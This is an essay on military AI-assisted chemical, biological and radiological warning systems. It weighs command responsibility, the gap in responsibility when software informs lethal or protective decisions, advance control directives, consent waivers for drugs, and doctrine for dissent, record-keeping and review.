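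Striking a weapons store can release what is inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count secondary hazards from striking an enemy's weapons as CBRN incidents, and the demolition at Khamisiyah created such a hazard. The stronger the evidence that a store is full, the greater the likely danger of striking it, but striking an empty store achieves little. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations but not to chemical depots, so people downwind of a depot depend on the general rules of proportionality and precaution.

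The effects of bombing a store depend on what it contains. An intense fire can destroy much of a nerve agent or kill many germs, but an explosion that only breaks the containers may spread them. No fire or explosion can destroy radioactivity, so bombing a radiological store can only move the material around. Planners can also choose a target other than the store. The 2017 US strike on Shayrat hit aircraft and other parts of the base, and US officials said they deliberately avoided a place where they believed Syria kept sarin. Ground troops might be able to seize a depot, though at much greater risk to themselves.

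Hitting a store can make attribution harder too. Syria's allies said the release at Khan Shaykhun was accidental and came from a bombed rebel depot. The Joint Investigative Mechanism checked two suspected storage sites and could link neither to the sarin release. If American missiles released gas from an enemy store, the enemy could accuse the United States of a chemical attack, and the first detector alarms would not show whether the gas came from the store or from an American chemical weapon.

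### How the three views handle the gap

The SROE already separate a hazard from an enemy, so a commander who fires at the nearest militia because of a detector reading has misapplied them. Presidents made the disputed decisions in all three strikes, with advisers and several days to think, so more detailed rules for an air base would not have prevented the strike on Al-Shifa. Both points support leaving the rules alone. But a base commander may have only one minute and a coloured box to go on, and the public rules do not require the box to show which of the four findings it represents.

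Detecting an agent doesn't establish who released it or whether another attack is coming. For supporters of automatic responses, this is a reason to automate widely where the presence of a threat is enough to justify the response, and very little elsewhere. A siren can sound before anyone knows who released the gas, and automatic fire at an incoming missile doesn't depend on what the missile carries. But software that chose a launch site as a target, using a wind model and a list of known groups, would have to determine without human help who was responsible and whether they would attack again. In Syria, identifying the attacker took human investigators months or years, even with laboratories and witnesses.

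Written limits could require the software to report the four findings separately and forbid it to combine them into one score when anyone is considering force. For a strike on a suspected store, a hypothetical rule might require two independent sources on who controls the site, recent evidence of preparations, and a forecast of where the contents would drift. Following such a rule would take too long when a drone is already spraying the crew, but there is usually time before a planned strike. If each office that vouched for the intelligence on Al-Shifa had been required to name its original source, Berger could have seen that two apparent confirmations probably came from the same report.

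## Who is responsible, and what commanders owe to soldiers and civilians

An official who counts one intelligence report as two, or an engineer who sets a threshold too low, can help cause a death without giving an order. Under military law, the question of responsibility starts with the commander, who may never have heard of either of them.

### When a commander is to blame

Command responsibility, in the strict legal sense, makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, military commanders are guilty if they had effective control over the offenders, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or report them for prosecution.

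This doctrine fits a false chemical alarm badly, because there is usually no crime for the commander to answer for. Software can't commit a crime, and a crew that shoots down a crop sprayer in the honest and reasonable belief that it is attacking them probably hasn't committed one either. In October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban-held compound. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because, it said, none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

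The commander's own decisions are a more likely source of blame. Lawyers compare them with those of a "reasonable commander", a competent officer making sensible use of the information available at the time. One early case concerned Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. In 1948 a US military tribunal acquitted him of that charge because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from what he knew.

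The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but they can still be accused of making no effort to learn the facts. Trabucco and Larsen want Denmark to treat AI as a skill that officers learn through education and command exercises, as well as a technology. An officer with that training would have less excuse for misreading a threat level. If the army never offered the training, much of the fault for a misreading lies with whoever issued the software. Trabucco and Larsen also discuss whether states must give decision-support software the legal review that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. If states don't have to, a commander can't assume that a lawyer has examined the software.

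Both following a wrong warning and ignoring a right one can be blameworthy, depending on what the officer did and how much time there was to check:

| | Probably excusable | Probably blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false warning | Masking the base after one alarm | Shooting because the box is red, with time to look at the readings |
| Ignoring a true warning | Delaying a strike for a ten-minute test while everyone is masked | Switching off a noisy detector and putting nothing in its place |

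In two cases in the late 1980s, the US Navy treated a failure to fire very differently from a mistaken shooting. In May 1987 the frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf, and two missiles killed 37 of its crew. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, and both left the service. The next year the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Navy did not discipline its captain. Two cases with different circumstances prove little, but a captain in the Gulf could easily have concluded that firing was safer for his career than waiting. Psychological research on blame for inaction would suggest the opposite.

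### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that it would be wrong to fight with such weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander who sends it out can't control which target it chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

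The responsibility gap should be smaller with decision-support software, because a person still has to act. But *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article about AI advice on nuclear weapons, asks whether the operator, the developer or the AI should be responsible for a recommendation. The same question arises with a chemical alarm.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, sets out the basic conditions for moral blame. The person must be free to decide, know enough, be capable of making the decision and be able to foresee its consequences. Suppose the wreckage of a crop-spraying drone kills a villager. The captain who approved the shot had only ten seconds and a red box on a screen to go on. The engineer who lowered the threshold understood the software but did not know that the authority to shoot depended on it. The colonel who signed the rule knew about that authority but not about the new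 threshold. The supplier had disclosed a false alarm rate, but it was measured in another climate. Each of them has an excuse because none of them knew all the relevant facts.

The reply is that most of these people could have found out what they didn't know. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make a version of this argument from civil law, where a person need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They conclude that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and no defence for whoever deploys it. The same reasoning applies to detectors. People who work with them know that they give false alarms, so a colonel who ties permission to fire to a threat level can foresee that a crew will one day fire at something harmless.

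Intelligence officers have been disciplined before for errors in targeting data. In May 1999 US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The pilots hit the building their orders specified, but CIA officers had wrongly placed a Yugoslav arms agency at that site, and the databases used to check targets did not show the embassy's new address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

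A military version of this reply mostly couldn't rely on civil courts. US law generally bars service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service, and it excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. Someone inside the armed forces would therefore have to ask what the colonel should have foreseen. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. A CBR system's log could have the same defect if it recorded "alarm authorised, 03:10" but not who approved the setting.

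For CBR warning, the gap seems to come more from dividing knowledge among several people than from anything specific to AI. It would be harder to close if a system kept learning after deployment and nobody could explain why its assessment had changed, but no such system appears in the public descriptions of CSC2.

Sometimes the villager will die even though everyone was careful. No one need be blamed for such an accident, but the family still has a claim, and a government can compensate them without first deciding who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without accepting legal liability.

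### Making the decision in advance

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record how they want to be treated if they become unable to decide. Before deployment, authorised people would consult experts and decide, without time pressure, which actions an autonomous system may take in given circumstances. They would remain accountable for that decision. If the system later did something unreasonable, investigators could compare its behaviour with the directive.

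The signature means little unless the signers understand the system. Devitt wants them to work with it during development, trials and exercises, and to use simulations to slow down a fast system so that they can think through each decision, or speed up a slow one so that they can see a pattern.

Commanders need to review CBR warning rules both slowly and quickly. The colonel at the air base could go through a nerve agent attack one sensor reading at a time and decide at each point what the software may do. The colonel could then watch six months of alarms in an afternoon and see how often diesel smoke would have set off a false alarm and woken everyone. Few officers see the consequences of a threshold before they approve it.

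The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the colonel would be accepting risks for a crew and a village. A patient's directive also tends to come from someone who knows the patient's values, while the colonel will probably have moved to another post within a few years. A successor should have to sign the colonel's directive again or let it lapse. The village can't sign it, but its mayor could at least say what residents would want to know and when farmers spray.

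Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, leaves the legal details to others and expects any such contract to connect with ROE. She also accepts that it is an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough. The proposal works much better for a siren, which has few possible effects, than for a system that chooses whom to shoot. An advance directive is also useless if the colonel signs it hastily, as a tired captain might approve an alert.

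### Harm from protective orders

Protective orders can kill people, but public assurances about military AI mostly concern decisions to use lethal force. Hegseth, for example, told senators that AI was not making lethal decisions. Such assurances can suggest that software may safely make all other decisions, including protective ones.

When Iraq fired missiles at Israel in early 1991, the Israeli authorities told people to put on gas masks and go into sealed rooms. None of the missiles carried gas. Israeli doctors counted two people killed directly by the missiles, seven who suffocated because they used their masks wrongly, and about 230 who went to hospital after injecting themselves with atropine, a nerve agent antidote they didn't need. Trained soldiers would make fewer of these mistakes. The instructions may still have been right, since nobody could know what the next warhead would contain.

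The danger to soldiers comes mainly from heat. Under US Army guidance, leaders should add 10°F to their measure of heat stress for people doing easy work in full protective gear, and 20°F for harder work. A mild reading of 75°F then becomes 95°F, in the highest heat category, where the Army's tables allow about 20 minutes of moderate work in an hour. A unit that has to repair a runway by dawn may not finish. If the runway was for medical flights, wounded people elsewhere may die because of the order to mask.

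Evacuation can harm civilians more than the threat they are fleeing. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, more than 50 patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after a hurried evacuation, probably from cold, dehydration and untreated illness. A slower departure with medical staff would have exposed patients to somewhat more radiation, but fewer would probably have died.

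These cases don't show that an officer must approve every order to put on masks, because people already used their judgement when they wrote the drill. An evacuation, though, depends on facts that nobody can know when writing a drill, such as who is on a ventilator that night. Whether a decision is lethal is therefore a poor guide to whether a person should make it. Better guides are how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to think.

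### Drugs without consent

US law already reserves for the President the decision to give soldiers experimental drugs, or approved drugs for an unapproved use, without their consent. Under 10 U.S.C. 1107, the President must determine in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security. The Secretary of Defense may request a waiver of consent and must notify Congress if the President grants one. Soldiers must still receive written notice of what the drug is, why they are getting it and its possible side effects. Under a companion section, the President alone can remove soldiers' option to refuse products authorised only for emergencies. No President appears to have publicly granted a waiver under section 1107.

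The law followed a disputed episode that began in December 1990, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the Pentagon dispense with consent where it considered consent infeasible to obtain. Perhaps 250,000 troops then took pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that helps antidotes work against the nerve agent soman if taken before exposure. Record-keeping was poor, and researchers still argue about whether the pills contributed to veterans' later illnesses.

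A threat level could easily influence such a decision. The pills work only if soldiers start them early, so a commander has to order them based on a forecast. A false "high" could put thousands of people on a drug for days. Software should not be able to trigger that order. Nor could the President properly base a waiver on a colour-coded threat level alone, because the President has to weigh national security in general and not just the chance of an attack.

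Slow drug development creates pressure to use unlicensed drugs. DVIDS's *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions* says developing and fielding a medical countermeasure usually takes more than five years, by which time it may no longer match the threat. Myers reports in *U.S. Military Races to Create Protective Troop “Shield” Against Chemical Weapons* that the military's CBRN medical office is trying to speed up work on a drug that would protect troops from nerve agents before exposure. The office received 36 submissions and wants the drug to have FDA approval.

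Once the FDA approves a drug for the use in question, a commander can order soldiers to take it, and section 1107 no longer protects their right to refuse. It would therefore be sensible to agree before approval who may order soldiers to take the new drug, and on what evidence.

### Troops in masks and villagers without them

Commanders have a duty to protect their troops, but philosophers disagree about how much extra risk soldiers should take to spare civilians. In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that a state's duty to its own soldiers, who are citizens in uniform, comes before its duty to foreign civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must accept more danger to avoid killing civilians of any nationality. They reasoned that soldiers, unlike civilians, are trained and equipped to threaten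 other people.

That debate concerned attacks on militants among civilians. At the air base, a masked crew with doubtful evidence can hold fire at less risk to itself than to the villagers. If the drone is spraying sarin, waiting may kill more villagers than crew members, so the crew can't assume that holding fire is always safer for civilians.

Responsibility for civilians can include deciding who gets a gas mask. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Israel issued masks to its citizens, including settlers in the occupied West Bank, but not to most Palestinians there. One of those Palestinians, Miladi Morcos, petitioned Israel's Supreme Court. The court ruled that the military commander had to treat the area's residents equally, and it ordered the army to distribute masks to the Palestinians. The army didn't have enough, so most Palestinians there had none when the missile attacks began.

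An occupying army owes the people around it more than a force stationed at an allied air base does, because it governs them. The host government is mainly responsible for the village beside the base. But the base may be the reason anyone would release gas there, so its commander has a strong moral duty to share what the detectors show. On American soil, the armed forces prepare to do much more. HSToday's *Soldiers Validate Readiness for Domestic WMD Response During Fort Bragg Exercise* describes a February 2026 rehearsal in which troops surveyed a contaminated site, pulled people from damaged buildings, and decontaminated and treated casualties.

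Warning the village has little downside. At a 9% chance of attack, "possible gas release, go indoors and close the windows" is reasonable advice, while "evacuate now" might put families on a road under the cloud. Base commanders may worry that a warning will reveal where their sensors are, or that villagers will stop listening after several false alarms. Both problems are easier to solve with the mayor beforehand than during an alert.

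### Fighting through a biological attack

The U.S. Army published a biodefence strategy in September 2026. The strategy aims for the Army to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). An implementation plan followed in October. *El Pentágono incluirá la “guerra biológica” en sus ejercicios rutinarios*, a report in Uruguay's Caras y Caretas based on Fox News, says the plan adds biological attacks to routine combat training for the first time. The first two years cover policy, coordination and specialist training, and more advanced technology comes later.

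RedState's *Soldiers Now Training to Fight Through Bioweapon Attacks* (2026) quotes Alison Tamasi, a senior official at the Army agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, as saying that the Army can "probably not" protect every soldier from every possible biological threat. That is surely true, but it leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it.

The plan can be defended as good for the soldiers themselves. A unit that stops working at the first fever may be overrun, and one that has practised working through an outbreak may lose fewer people. The plan may also make an attack less likely. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes a Pentagon framework that aims to deter attackers by denying them any benefit from a biological weapon. If it works, the extra danger that some soldiers accept will reduce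 the danger to everyone.

The Army has knowingly accepted this kind of risk before. In the autumn of 1918 General Peyton March, its chief of staff, kept packed troopships sailing to France during the influenza pandemic, although he was certain that some of the soldiers would die of it. The Military Health System's *Weighing the Risks to Force and Mission in a Public Health Crisis* (2023) recounts how he explained the decision, and the medical advice he had overruled, to President Woodrow Wilson. Germany signed an armistice weeks later, so many of those troops weren't needed at the front, but under the reasonable-commander standard that can't be held against March. The President knew who had made the decision, why, and what the doctors had recommended.

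In 2026 the same choice could fall to a colonel who has been given a threat level and has an hour to decide. Tamasi's example was a simulated norovirus outbreak at a military port, where medical staff try to contain the illness while logistics staff keep vital supplies moving. Norovirus is rarely fatal in healthy adults, but dockworkers would take it home to people who never agreed to any military risk. With a deadlier disease, the decision to keep working would also affect the town's safety, so the commander shouldn't make it without the civilian health authorities.

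A 1998 outbreak at Fort Bliss, Texas, shows why finding the cause matters. A norovirus-like illness halted air-defence training there. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, someone with soiled hands had contaminated the nozzles of a drinks fountain, so the outbreak was neither an attack nor a random natural event. Alert commanders with good medical advice contained it quickly.

New tools could provide that advice sooner. At a 2026 exercise in Washington State, officers said a CBRN report that once took 20 to 30 minutes could go out in under a minute, and that gene sequencing could identify an agent in under six hours. DVIDS's *Joint Force Refines CBRN Defense and Response Capabilities at JBLM* quotes Captain Amina Zeidan, a microbiologist, who said her team could tell a commander what the agent is and "what to do next". In DVIDS's *Supporting the Front Lines* (2026), an official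 calls the department's scientists "already part of the operational chain of command". That is welcome if it means commanders listen to them, but a scientist has no authority to order a quarantine, and a commander who orders one on bad advice is still accountable for it.

Superiors may also limit a commander's freedom to protect people. Breaking Defense (2020) recounts a New York Times report that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had warned the US commander in South Korea not to take steps against the coronavirus without clearing them with the Pentagon. The Secretary of the Army replied that Esper wanted to be kept informed, not to hold a veto. A colonel given such a warning might struggle to tell whether he needed approval or only had to report what he was doing.

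Commanders set dose limits for radiation, but the public accounts of the biodefence plan mention no equivalent for disease. The Army still has to decide how to measure readiness. It could, for example, allow a colonel to accept a risk of mild illness, but allow only a general to keep a unit working through a disease likely to kill one patient in a hundred.

### Refusing an order

US service members must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful, so soldiers who refuse an order do so at their own risk. The main exception is an order that a person of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and soldiers who obey that kind of order cannot use it as a defence.

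An order can be lawful even if it rests on a machine's assessment, and even if that assessment is wrong. The subordinate's knowledge matters more. If a captain tells a missile crew to fire at a drone because the screen shows a high threat, and the crew knows nothing else about the drone, they will almost certainly have to obey. If they can see a farmer guiding it along rows of crops, they know that it is a civilian object and poses no threat, and they should refuse. An order to fire on the nearest militia because a detector has sounded would also be unlawful if nothing connected the militia with the gas and nobody had declared the militia hostile.

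A soldier who refuses an order to take medicine may go to prison despite having a good legal argument. Hundreds of US service members refused the anthrax vaccine from the late 1990s, and many lost rank or their careers. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, so the Pentagon could not compel its use without consent or a presidential waiver. The FDA completed the approval the next year. In 2006 the highest US military court nevertheless upheld the conviction of a soldier who had refused the vaccine.

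Few people in a control room will want to risk refusing an order when they have only seconds to decide, so giving them a way to disagree without refusing is more useful. On the Vincennes, one officer warned that the approaching aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the warning and went ahead with the attack. A procedure could have required a pause after that warning, for instance by calling for one more attempt to identify the aircraft whenever a crew member said it might be civilian.

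### What doctrine would have to settle

Doctrine on AI-assisted CBR warning would first need a standard of evidence for each response. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026) reports that the Army's new operations guidance calls for using AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it. Without a separate standard, CBR staff may assume that the same haste applies to them. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". The sample air base rule, which treats masking, evacuation and force separately, could be a starting point, with a check on patients added before any evacuation.

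Doctrine would also have to protect dissent. Any crew member should be able to say that the threat level looks wrong, and whoever is in charge should have to answer, even if only to acknowledge the objection before firing. An objection shouldn't delay anyone in putting on a mask. Superiors would have to avoid punishing honest objections that turn out to be wrong, because otherwise people will object only when they are certain, and they almost never are during a gas alarm.

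The records need to show what the officer could see, so they should include the raw readings, the display as it appeared at the time, the software version, the threshold, the name of whoever approved it, and any objections. Armies will want to classify much of this, but they could still release a version without the sensor details to show an ally or a villager's family whether anyone looked at the evidence before the shot.

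Military aviation offers a good model for review after the event. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. In one, investigators look for the cause to prevent another crash, and they can promise witnesses that their statements won't lead to punishment. With that promise, an engineer is more likely to admit to having lowered a threshold. The other investigation gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public, and a bereaved family is more likely to get an answer from it.

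Reviewers would also learn from alarms that hurt nobody. If a crew nearly fired at the orchard drone but stopped because someone recognised the farmer, the threshold was just as wrong as if the drone had come down on the village.
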